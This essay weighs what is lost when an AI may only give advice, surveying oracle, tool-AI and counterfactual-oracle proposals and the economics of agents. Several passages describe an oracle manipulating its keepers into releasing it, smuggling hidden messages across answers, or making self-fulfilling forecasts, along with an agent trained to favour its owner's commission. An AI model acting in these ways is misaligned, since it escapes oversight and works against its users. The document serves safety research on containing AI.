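# What is lost when an AI may only give advice: the helpfulness cost of passive systems

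## What does it mean to restrict an AI to advice, and what is the cost?

An advice-only restriction lets an AI system output answers, predictions or plans but leaves every action in the world to a person. The idea comes from work on the safety of very capable AI. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, studied the purest version, the oracle AI, which only answers questions. It concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still potentially dangerous. The restriction also makes the system less useful, and this loss is the helpfulness cost. Its size depends on the task, the people who receive the advice and how the AI acquired its abilities.

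A traveller who has to be in New York on Friday morning could have an AI system search for flights, book and pay for one, and rearrange everything if the airline cancels. If the system may only give advice, it can find the same flight and write the same itinerary, but the traveller has to book and pay for it. If the airline then cancels at two in the morning, the system can find the best replacement within seconds and send a message about it, but the traveller is asleep, and the seat is gone by seven.

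Some AI systems can already do the whole job. Booking.com's agent Lola can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants, as Dent reported in *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (2026). United Airlines, however, has banned AI agents from booking flights for customers, as Stoltz described in *The Right and Wrong Way to Use AI Agents* (2026). An advice-only restriction would be broader than United's ban, because it would cover every action the system might take rather than one kind of action at one airline.

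### From answering to acting

An AI's permissions can range from only answering questions to acting with full freedom, with several levels in between. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named three types of system at different points in this range. *Superintelligence 15*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises them. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be long-range. These terms also cover fairly ordinary systems. A pocket calculator is a narrow oracle, and an AI that worked unsupervised in an ordinary office would be a sovereign.

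| Permission | What the system does with the trip | Advice-only? | Nearest of Bostrom's types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a question | Lists the flights that land before nine on Friday | Yes | Oracle |
| Recommends a plan | Sets out a full itinerary, with prices and a fallback | Yes | Oracle |
| Acts with step approval | Asks before each purchase, then makes it | No | Genie, with a check at every step |
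| Acts after plan approval | Shows the itinerary once, then books all of it | No | Genie, with a preview |
| Acts freely | Books, pays and rebooks without asking | No | Sovereign |

Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI", which works out options and displays them for a person to use, belongs in the second row. A genie doesn't have to offer a preview. If it doesn't, the person's only approval is the command itself, and the system falls somewhere between the last two rows. Bostrom thought the distinction between genies and sovereigns was slight.

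A system is advice-only if a person carries out the action. The easiest case to misclassify is step approval, where the AI acts once a person has approved the step. FinWave Japan's *Travelportなど4社、AIエージェントが航空券の検索・予約・決済・発券を完了* (2026) reports that the travel-technology company Travelport, Mastercard and two other firms announced a live demonstration of this in November 2026. An AI agent found a flight, the user approved the exact booking and amount, and the agent then started the payment that led to a ticket. A payment that did not match the approval would not have gone through, and any further purchase would have needed new approval from the cardholder. The user controlled the purchase, but the AI made it, so the system was not advice-only. Still, as with advice, no ticket is bought if the traveller is asleep when a decision is needed.

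Bostrom also held that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they do not differ in their ultimate capabilities. An oracle can do the work of a genie if a person keeps asking it what to do next and then does it. This suggests that restricting an AI to advice might lose little helpfulness, but the emulation runs only as fast as the person can read and type, and only for as long as they follow the advice.

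The border between advice and action is not perfectly clear either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that an oracle in contact with a persistent world is itself an agent, one that acts through text and has weaker control over events. Its recommendations are meant to change what people do. To mean anything, an advice-only rule has to treat text that a person reads and weighs as advice, and text that a machine executes automatically as action. A system whose "suggested" commands run on a computer without a person reviewing them first is therefore not advice-only.

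Engineers have long ranked degrees of automation, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. This scale has no clear point at which advice stops and action begins, because it measures autonomy, meaning how far the designers let a system run without its user. Feng and colleagues separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In their example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision has little agency and a lot of autonomy.

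An advice-only restriction limits an AI's agency but still lets it work continuously. For example, an AI travel adviser could watch fares all night and write a new plan every ten minutes.

The terms in these scales can mislead. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the agent contacts an "approver" only when it gets stuck or reaches a risk that needs approval, which is far looser than requiring approval for every step. The "consultant" in that scheme is the person. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, presents it alongside an earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, in which the consultant is an AI that plays a substantive role but only when a person invokes it.

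### One model, two uses

The helpfulness cost is the value an AI would add to a task if it were allowed to act, minus the value it would add if it were only allowed to advise, not counting any difference in harm. Suppose a storm strands 100 travellers. If the AI is allowed to act, it gets 90 of them to their destination in time. If it can only send each of them a recommendation, 60 arrive in time, so the helpfulness cost is 30 on-time arrivals.

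It can also come out negative. Travellers know things the system does not, and a person who catches its bad recommendations may do better than the system would alone. A ticket to the wrong city enters this sum as a failed task. An emptied bank account is a harm and stays out of it for the moment. (The distinction gets blurry in the middle, for instance with a ticket to the wrong city that nobody can refund.)

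A fair test of the advice-only restriction uses the same model throughout and varies only its permission to use tools. Feng and colleagues do something close to this when they follow a single request through all five of their levels of autonomy, with the model, tools and environment fixed. They argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy separately from the level of capability. We would learn little from comparing a current agent with an older chatbot that can only make suggestions, because the result would mix the effect of the restriction with the difference between the two models.

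This also separates the helpfulness cost from most of what researchers call the alignment tax. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, an essay on the costs of safer models, defines the tax as any additional cost of aligning an AI system, and divides it into lost performance, development expense and delay before release. If the term covers any loss from making an AI safer, the helpfulness cost is one kind of alignment tax. But studies of the tax usually compare a model with a retrained version of itself. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, defines its "safety tax" as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training. An advice-only restriction could leave that figure at zero, because the model would answer every test question as well as before, even though it could not get the traveller a seat.

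*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* proposes measuring lost performance by the extra computing a model needs to make up for it. If an aligned model always has to produce two attempts and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This unit is sensible when the model's answers are what fall short, but it doesn't suit the restriction to advice well, because more computing may improve the recommendation but won't wake the traveller who has to act on it. The two extremes described in LessWrong's reference page *Alignment tax* do apply: at one end safety takes away no performance, and at the other it takes away all of it. An advice-only system can be near both extremes on the same trip, since the restriction takes away almost nothing when the traveller has a question about visa rules but may take away all of the system's usefulness when the flight is cancelled.

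Refusals are a separate loss from the restriction to advice. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with safety measures conservative enough to interfere with some legitimate uses, which the essay on alignment taxes counts as lost performance. A user whose request is refused gets no help with it, whereas a user of an advice-only system gets a whole plan but has to carry it out. The two losses are independent, since an advice-only system might never refuse a request and a system that acts freely might refuse half of them.

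### Where the value goes

The loss has four parts. The first is good advice that people do not follow. The following rate is the share of cases in which a person does what the AI advises. A low rate does harm only where the advice was better than what the person did instead, so a traveller who turns down a poor connection the AI suggested has lost nothing. The alternative to advice is delegation, which means handing over the decision itself. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026) reviews the long-standing economic research on delegation, which treats it as a transfer of authority between parties who know different things and want different things. An AI that only advises leaves the decision, and any mistakes in making it, to the traveller.

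An advice-only AI also loses time waiting for people. *Superintelligence 15* observes that a machine that waits for consent needs someone on hand to give it. How much this matters depends on how often consent is needed. A daily check-in would cause little delay if the system did a vast number of tasks in between, but work could become very slow if a person had to understand every decision about how the system used its own internal resources. *Superintelligence 16 tool AIs*, from the same reading group, adds that people may be scarce as well as slow compared with AI. If they are scarce, requests will queue even when each reply takes only a moment. Step approval also makes the AI wait, so experiments on it are evidence about this loss even though the AI in them is not advice-only.

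A person acting on an AI's advice cannot carry out some tasks at all, however willing and prompt they are. They cannot get a seat that comes free for three seconds if they have to read a message first, or finish a job that takes more separate actions than a person could perform. In other cases, nobody knows what to do with the AI's answer. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes a system that could safely report whether a theorem has a proof in set theory, and comments that "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". The more narrowly an AI's answers are restricted, the more a person has to contribute to make them useful.

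The last part is ability that the AI never gains because nobody trained it to act. A developer who intends to sell only advice might train the travel system on records of what human clerks booked, without ever letting it make a booking and see the result. Genewein and colleagues, citing earlier work by Ortega and others, list as an open problem of current systems that such third-person data can lack the causal information needed to learn to make decisions. For example, a record may include the clerk's choice of a later flight but not what the clerk knew. The researchers also say that this problem has eased to some degree with newer models, and they leave open when second-hand experience is enough in practice. The size of this part is therefore much less certain than that of the other three.

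The fourth part also fits the definition less well. If the restriction changes how the model is trained, we are no longer comparing two uses of one model, and "the same AI" has to mean whatever a developer could have built with the same effort. The first three parts can be measured on a single model by switching its permission to act on and off, but they overlap. The traveller who wakes at seven and ignores a recommendation for a flight that has already filled up is recorded as not following advice, even though the real loss came from the five-hour wait, so a careful estimate would count that seat only once.

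The harm that the restriction prevents has to be subtracted from these costs. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of Travelport, told Mills (2026), in *Seeking Value*, that delayed and rerouted flights are the hardest part of servicing trips with AI, though his company sells booking software and so has an interest in the subject. Mills adds that errors over refunds can bring large regulatory penalties. If Jordan is right, the cancelled flight at two in the morning is where the advice-only traveller loses most and also where a system free to act is most likely to do damage, so the restriction could be a net loss or a net gain. Where the risks are catastrophic, the harm prevented might far outweigh the cost. Even then, *Superintelligence 15* warns, costs that are minor compared with the value of avoiding a catastrophe may still be too large for closely overseen systems to compete with freer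 ones.

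## How useful did the first proposers expect an advice-only AI to be?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expected an AI that only gave advice to be very useful. In 2012 he published a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of very capable AI. One of his objections, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. He argued that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to handle almost any intellectual task, could be "extraordinarily useful" as a tool and much safer than it would be as an agent.

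### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores each one on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. Users who dislike the route can change a setting to see another, but the program does not drive the car. As Karnofsky described it, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool displays it together with its likely effects and the other actions that scored well. If programmers can separate these two steps, they can replace the instruction to carry out the action with an instruction to display it. Karnofsky believed that they could do this with nearly all existing software.

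This is close to the comparison that defines the helpfulness cost, because the tool and the agent use the same calculation in different ways. But Karnofsky compared them only on safety. "Extraordinarily useful" describes the value of the advice, and he didn't estimate how much more the agent would achieve.

Karnofsky had been more specific a year earlier, in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In the edited transcript, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed a "Google Maps AGI", for which Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code. The program works out what the user wants, uses a fixed body of data to predict the outcome of every possible action, scores the outcomes and reports the best action. Only the prediction step would have to surpass what people and computers could already do. Karnofsky thought such a system could easily be intelligent enough to "create all-powerful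 weapons, cure every disease, etc."

Tallinn replied that a short program could turn this tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best action and carrying that out. Karnofsky thought this was probably right, but said a program that can only send data might accomplish less than a well-funded, able-bodied person. If so, an advice-only AI would be more helpful than an agent on some tasks, because the person it advises has a body and money, which the program lacks.

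Tallinn also wrote that if several groups had such systems, each would be under pressure to cut the time its system spent idle before the next human interaction. Karnofsky accepted this but didn't think it mattered much, because he expected whichever group switched its system on first to gain a decisive lead, even if it was only a day ahead. That assumes the advice would be so good that the group would keep its lead even if people were slow to carry it out. Curing every disease would be a hard test of this assumption, since people would have to run the trials and make the drugs. But an AI that could act would need trials too, so restricting it to advice would delay the cures only by the extra time people take to do the work.

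Karnofsky did not expect the restriction to last forever, either. In a later discussion with the institute's Eliezer Yudkowsky, he proposed that developers have the system display its plan, question it about the effects, and carry out the plan by other means. They would repeat this until they were confident that its plans were reliably safe. At that point, he wrote, "more automation may be called for". On this view, helpfulness is lost during a trial period, and the total loss depends heavily on how long the trial takes.

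### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the critique in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). Much of the reply is about how hard a safe tool would be to build and whether the institute's specialists would still have work to do, but two of its arguments concern usefulness.

Most software already acts without asking. Computers reallocate their memory, cars adjust their fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Yudkowsky thought Karnofsky had overlooked these cases because people mainly notice the software that shows them things. In most uses, he argued, human advice costs too much or adds too little to be worth including. This is good evidence that an advice-only AI would be much less helpful for small, fast decisions. It is weaker evidence about the large, slow decisions Karnofsky had in mind, such as how to treat a disease.

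The other argument is that a plan found through a vast search may be impossible to explain. No program can examine every possible action, so it has to take shortcuts, and the plan it finds depends on those shortcuts as well as on the user's goal. If Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, tells a player to move a pawn, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Or an AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, when nobody can work out whether the protein will fold as predicted. Yudkowsky expected that after a dozen answers like these, which users would have to take "on faith", they would demand that every plan be understandable.

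He thought this demand would cause new trouble, and borrowed an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI answers that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and dies. The answer was understandable and proved accurate at no expense, but it was useless to the patient.

Karnofsky answered in the comments that Google Maps's calculations are also unlike his own reasoning. A printout of them would mean nothing to him, but he could judge the result from the route map. Yudkowsky replied that Google Maps is far simpler than a mind. He said reasons would be much harder to extract from the 107 blended algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest in film recommendation. He planned to keep some parts of his own future AI understandable to its programmers, and guessed that this might account for 30% of the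 total difficulty. Karnofsky suspected that the Netflix team had good ways of seeing why their system recommended what it did, and neither man persuaded the other.

### When a plan is easier to check than to find

A user can often check whether a plan works without retracing the search behind it, as Yudkowsky's own example of the Rubik's Cube shows. By his account, it took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve every position in 20 or fewer. Anyone can check one of the program's solutions in under a minute by turning the cube. This check doesn't show whether a shorter solution exists, but a user who gets a working plan instead of the best one has usually lost little.

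The protein takes more work to check. A laboratory could make it and see how it folds, even if nobody could have predicted the shape, but clinical trials to find out whether it cures patients would take years. People could still test the advice rather than take it on trust. The time and expense of the trials count as a loss from limiting the AI to advice only if an AI that was free to act could safely skip them.

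The pawn move is different again, because a player can't replay the game without it. But the player can check how the program's earlier advice turned out over several hundred games. That record is a sound basis for trust if the decisions are similar and a few failures are tolerable. A government that wants advice on a war has no such record.

The biggest gap in all these checks is that they can miss side effects. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that frees up a lot of computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collection. A user who checks only whether the storage is free would be satisfied. To warn the user, the AI would have to recognise that music matters to people. It could list every consequence instead, but the list would be too long for anyone to finish reading.

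So Yudkowsky's argument is strong for plans that people can try only once, or whose goal leaves out much of what they care about, but weak for puzzles, proofs and anything else that people can test easily and completely. His examples don't support the further claim that the most valuable plans are the ones nobody can check. A cure for cancer would be among the most valuable answers, and doctors could test it.

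Karnofsky later changed his mind about part of the dispute. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky (2016) explained that he had initially guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned about the risks, and that the tool–agent distinction had seemed likely to be one of them. He gave up that guess as he got to know the field. His change of mind was about the experts and doesn't settle how useful a tool would be.

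He had also predicted in 2012 that AGI would be a tool by default. The April 2023 essay *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* treats this as a fairly concrete forecast and contrasts it with the writer Gwern's claim that AIs limited to supporting people will be less intelligent and less economically valuable. The forecast looks doubtful now that companies offer agents such as Booking.com's Lola.

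### Oracles on a tighter leash

Karnofsky put no limit on what his tool could say. In *Thinking inside the box*, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were more worried about what a very intelligent system might do with that freedom. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives a shorter version of their analysis. It rates the potential value of an oracle extremely high, since it warns that an oracle could offer its keepers "a world free of poverty, hunger, war, disease or death" in return for its release. It also advises readers to assume that any useful oracle is considerably more intelligent than its programmers. On these assumptions, the usefulness and the danger have the same source, so a precaution that reduces the danger may well make the oracle less useful.

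The paper considers an oracle whose answers are limited to "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would need much longer to talk anyone into anything. Letting it give a probability to three significant figures would increase the risk but reduce the number of follow-up questions users need. A probability to three decimal places is one of about 1,000 possible answers, and telling that many apart takes at least seven three-way replies. Each extra question also gives the oracle another chance to pass on a hidden message, so a tighter limit may take up a lot of users' time and add less safety than it seems to.

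Other precautions would also make the oracle less useful. Resetting it after every run would prevent some long-term plans from forming, but users would presumably have to explain a long project again each time. The paper also suggests asking the oracle only questions that people could answer themselves with enough time, then thoroughly checking perhaps a thousand of its answers, chosen at random after it has given them. If all thousand were right, users could be about 95% confident that its error rate on such questions was below 0.3%. This approach would save them a great deal of work, but they would learn only what they could have found out on their own.

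### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, tried to design oracles that would be both safe and useful under very pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and that release would earn it the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle in this position gives the answer that gets it released. Their counterfactual oracle earns nothing by doing so, because it gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. It works like this:

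1. Users ask for something that they can measure later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle produces its answer before it can know whether anyone will read it.
3. In most cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and the users then read the answer.
4. In a small, random share of cases, the system hides the answer from everyone. It waits three months, compares the answer with the actual price and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

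The reward follows a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the highest average score when a forecaster reports its true expectation. A common one is minus the squared error. If the price turns out to be F and the oracle answered o, the average squared error is the variance of F plus (o − m)², where m is the average value of F. The oracle can't change the variance, so it does best by answering m. Because only the hidden cases are rewarded, m is the average in a world where nobody has read the answer. In Viliam_Bur's example, the prediction of certain death would score poorly, because the patient would never have seen it.

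Armstrong and O'Rourke don't say how often the system should hide an answer. Hiding one in 100 seems a small loss to users, but the oracle learns only from the hidden answers. If it needed 500 of them to become accurate, users would have to ask about 50,000 questions. Hiding one in 10 would reduce that to about 5,000.

Users can also never recover a hidden answer. They can't ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer. Somebody also has to produce the outcome used to score the hidden answer. For example, an oracle can predict whether a medical treatment will work only if doctors still test the treatment when the answer is hidden.

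The design works best for questions about outcomes that don't depend on whether people read the answer, such as when a storm will pass. It does badly when the forecast changes the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company made a fixed profit if the forecast stayed hidden, or 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted profit if the forecast became public. A company with a fixed profit of 6 and a public forecast of 6 therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on the hidden forecasts but not on the public ones.

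By the same formula, a public forecast of 10.5 for that company would have been exactly right, since 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public forecasts would therefore have had a reason to forecast 10.5, raising the profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, so its users avoid a self-fulfilling forecast, but they have to work out for themselves what will happen once everyone has read it.

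### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design lets people read every answer but limits which answers the oracle can give. Users write a list of permitted answers, none of which could plausibly lead to the oracle's release, and the oracle picks one. They act on it, see what happens and reward the oracle for that answer alone. If the reward also depended on later answers, the oracle could gain by spreading a dangerous message over several harmless replies. In the paper's example, users list companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. With ten companies, the oracle would earn 1 for picking the best performer, 0 for the worst and something in between for the rest.

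A yes-or-no reply carries one bit of information, five bits can pick out one of 32 answers, and ten bits can pick out one of 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider users who trust messages of up to five bits but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. These users could get five bits from each of two oracles. This is safe if they can verify the first half of the answer and settle the reward before they consult the second oracle. If they can't, each oracle could supply half of a dangerous message.

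Yudkowsky's cancer protein shows how severe the limit is. Specifying a protein of 300 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, takes about 1,300 bits, or 260 five-bit replies. Users would have to verify each reply before asking for the next, but there is no obvious way to test the first one or two amino acids of a cure. If chemists have already drawn up 32 candidates, however, the AI can use a single five-bit reply to pick which one they should try first, which could save years of work.

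The oracle can also help with judgements that are hard to score. To choose between research projects, users could fund the oracle's choice along with another project picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The comparison costs them the price of a project that they might not otherwise have funded.

This design has its own trouble with forecasts that affect the outcome, because people always read the answer. It works if the best answer would also have been best had the oracle said nothing, a condition the paper calls "top answer preserving". For example, a share that was going to do best anyway may rise further when the oracle names it, but the answer is still right. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

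Both designs are much less useful than Karnofsky's tool. The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but only about things that somebody will measure. The low-bandwidth oracle can handle vaguer questions, but it can't explain its choice. Neither is built to supply a plan that its users haven't already thought of, which was much of the tool AI's appeal. Armstrong and O'Rourke expected further research to widen the range of questions that oracles could answer.

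### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) takes a middle position between the oracle and the unrestricted agent. Drexler expected advanced AI to arrive as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. One might translate documents, another might design circuits, and some would help develop new services. Together they could do the work of a general agent without any single system pursuing long-range goals.

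Some of these services act, so they are not advice-only. A rebooking service with authority over one trip and a fixed budget could move the traveller from the cancelled flight to another at two in the morning, and then stop. Drexler thought that direct AI control would tend to win in tasks such as missile guidance and financial trading, where speed is a large advantage. He saw much less pressure to hand over high-level strategy, because speed matters less there and leaders can use an AI's advice and still make the decision themselves. If he was right, people could keep the most consequential decisions and lose fairly little helpfulness, and most of the helpfulness lost under a strict advice-only rule would come from the many small, fast tasks that it also forbids.

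## Why would an AI that can act be worth more?

Drexler saw strong pressure to hand over control only where speed matters, but Gwern expected it almost everywhere. Gwern's economic argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is that people want things done and a person in the loop slows the work down. Gwern also argues that a system will learn more and reason better if it can choose its data, run experiments and decide how long to think. An advice-only restriction could therefore slow users' work and also make the advice worse.

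### Outcomes, and the time people take

A driver who asks Google Maps for a route wants to arrive, and would gladly do so without driving. Gwern adds that someone trading a share held for a few microseconds wants the profit, not excellent advice. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives an example of an instruction developers now want AI to handle: turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An AI adviser could write the business plan, but the owner would still have to run the shop.

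The slowdown follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Let h be the share of the original time that the person takes, and let s be the factor by which everything else speeds up. The whole job then gets faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

This can't exceed 1/h, however large s becomes. When an AI may only give advice, h covers the time a person needs to read the advice, decide and carry it out.

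| Person's share of the original time | Speed-up if the AI's part is 10 times faster | If it is 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |

If human review takes half the time a task originally took, even an AI that does the rest instantly can only double the speed. If review takes 10% of the time, the limit is ten times the original speed. Gwern applies this reasoning to high-frequency trading, where a limit of twice the present speed would cripple a firm.

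The pressure to remove the reviewer also grows as the AI improves. At first, removing a reviewer who takes 10% of the time makes the work only 11% faster (the essay rounds this to 10%). Once the AI's part runs 100 times faster, the same reviewer takes 92% of the time, and removing them makes the work 12 times faster. A firm might then accept an AI that is somewhat worse than the reviewer in other ways.

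These figures assume that the steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, uses the same formula but warns that real workflows are not serial. A faster AI may save no time if its output already had to wait for a scheduled review. In other cases, the AI can start the next job while a person checks the last one. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points to a related way around the limit, using the extra speed to take on more routine problems in the same time instead of finishing one sooner.

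An AI's speed helps only if the human work doesn't grow with the number of jobs. If every job needs half an hour of review, one person can clear two an hour, however fast the AI is. Ten reviewers could clear 20 an hour, but each job would still wait half an hour. Limiting the AI to advice therefore adds the cost of reviewers' wages when a delay does little damage, and makes the job impossible when the opportunity is gone in seconds.

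There is some evidence that review is the slow step. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026), a paper about a chip-design agent, reports that human review is the major bottleneck for the agent's developers. The only remedy they have found is for the designers to think through the main constraints before the agent starts.

Amdahl's law limits agents too. Genewein and colleagues note that an AI may propose new biological mechanisms at digital speed, but confirming them takes as long as the necessary chemical reactions and other physical processes. Suppose a drug project spends 30% of its time on analysis, 10% on human decisions and 60% on laboratory work and trials. An adviser that did the analysis instantly would make the project 1.4 times as fast. An agent that also made the decisions instantly would make it 1.7 times as fast, which is better, but by much less than one would guess from how fast the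 agent thinks.

A person can also make the result worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players improved play considerably by choosing among several moves the programs suggested. From around 2007, victories increasingly came from human mistakes that the opposing program could exploit, including clicks on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

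Chess, though, is an unusually favourable case for removing the person. The program has the whole position and an exact definition of winning, whereas a travel system may have no record that its user would rather miss a meeting than change planes twice.

Gwern predicts that people will prefer agents "unless they're considerably worse", while accepting that regulation, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow the move to them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls the economic incentives "inexorable", which is hard to reconcile with those exceptions. Still, the move to agents is clear enough at the companies that build the models. People there now review only a small selection of what AI agents do, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026).

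### Learning by choosing and trying

The argument about intelligence is less obvious, because it applies even to a user who only wants advice. Gwern uses "action" broadly, to include choosing which part of an input to study, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, how to design the next model and which experiment to run. In each case, a system that can choose tends to do better than one that follows a fixed procedure.

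Choosing which data to collect can greatly reduce how much is needed. Suppose a chemist wants to find the temperature at which a material fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. Testing at random temperatures takes on the order of 1,000 tests. If the chemist instead tests the middle of the remaining range each time, each result halves it, and ten tests are enough. In general, the number of tests falls from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the error the chemist will accept. Gwern cites this result from work by Settles on active learning, in which an algorithm picks the examples it learns from.

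But an adviser can pick the temperatures too. It recommends a test, the chemist runs it and reports the result, and ten rounds later they have the answer. So the gain comes from choosing which tests to run, and the restriction adds only the time it takes a person to run each one. That delay could still be serious for a system that needs ten million rounds.

Some useful data doesn't exist until somebody acts. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. The system has to make its best attempt, see how it fails and try again. Human records also have gaps. Gwern notes that programs that learn Go only from human games can have serious difficulty with certain bad strategies, because no competent person plays them and so the records contain no replies.

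AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the moves in human games. According to Gwern, this made it about as good as a professional, and playing against itself then made it superhuman. This is strong evidence that an AI can gain ability by learning from the results of its own moves. It is weaker evidence against advice-only use, because AlphaGo made those moves inside a computer, and the finished program could advise a person who places every stone by hand. A rule that an AI may only advise its users need not stop developers from training it in simulations, although few simulations are as good as a Go board.

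YouTube is a stranger case because its recommendations are only advice, and the viewer still decides whether to watch. It switched from predicting the next video to reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its choices. The system then learned from the effects of its advice. In a talk that Gwern quotes, the lead researcher called the switch YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and said that the system could "lead the users toward a different state".

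Gwern suspects the same of Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool. Google presumably tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase use, and drivers who follow the routes change the traffic that the program measures. A company could therefore fully obey an advice-only rule and still get much of the benefit of trial and error, with its users carrying out the trials. This would also bring back some of the danger, because the system would have learned to influence people.

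### Current models with and without tools

Much of Gwern's evidence is from before 2020, and developers have since built many of these choices into ordinary products. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, adjust how deeply and how long they reason for each prompt, according to *Behold Mythos!*. More thinking seems to go with better answers. On Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, the newer Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on a general index of ability, and it used nearly four times as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces) as the median model. But the models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show how much of the lead comes from thinking longer.

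A cleaner test gives one model the same questions with and without tools. *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page about the benchmark of that name, reports such a comparison for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. On 2,500 very hard questions, the model scored 56.8% by reasoning alone and 64.7% when it could search the web and run code. The model made about 18% fewer errors with tools. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for leaked answers. Part of the improvement may have come from extra thinking, since the run with tools allowed up to three million tokens per question.

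For the later Claude Mythos 5, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* gives 59.0% without tools and 64.5% with them, a smaller gain of 5.5 points. The newer model scored higher than the earlier one without tools, but almost the same with them.

Tools matter more in some kinds of work. On 100 prompts about real PDF documents, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the two models, reports scores of 72.7% with Anthropic's own test set-up and 87.6% with Python tools, so the tools removed more than half of the errors. Anthropic found that keeping notes in files improved Fable 5's results in the card game *Slay the Spire* three times as much as it improved those of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Better models may therefore gain more from tools on long tasks even if they gain less on exam questions.

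None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, which now shapes how most leading models use their tools. Genewein and colleagues credit the current wave of AI progress to models that learned passively, by predicting a very large, fixed body of data. They also say that scaling up this method alone would not be enough to reach AGI, and that developers already supplement it with heavy reinforcement learning, tools and longer reasoning.

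How much of the gain from tools users lose depends on how strict the rule is. A ban on all automatic commands prevents the system from searching the web or running code, so users lose all of the gain. A slightly looser rule could let the system read documents and do calculations on an isolated computer. This would recover most of the gain measured on the exam, but at some risk, because a web request can have effects of its own.

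### Can an agent always do at least as well?

Gwern gives a short proof that an agent can match or beat any tool. An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can choose to only send messages. It can also act, so it can do better when acting helps.

An agent can do everything a tool can do and more, so the best it can do for a user is at least as valuable as the best a tool can do. If this were the only consideration, limiting an AI to advice could never make it more helpful.

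The mathematics is right, but it compares the best choice in each set, and a real agent has to find that choice and have goals that favour it. Suppose a travel system can recommend a flight (worth 6 to the user), book the best flight (worth 9), or book the flight that pays the system's owner the highest commission (worth 2). It will book the best flight if its goals match the user's, but the high-commission flight if developers have trained it to earn commission. An adviser trained to earn commission would recommend that flight too, but the user could look at the price and refuse, so the user is better off with the smaller set.

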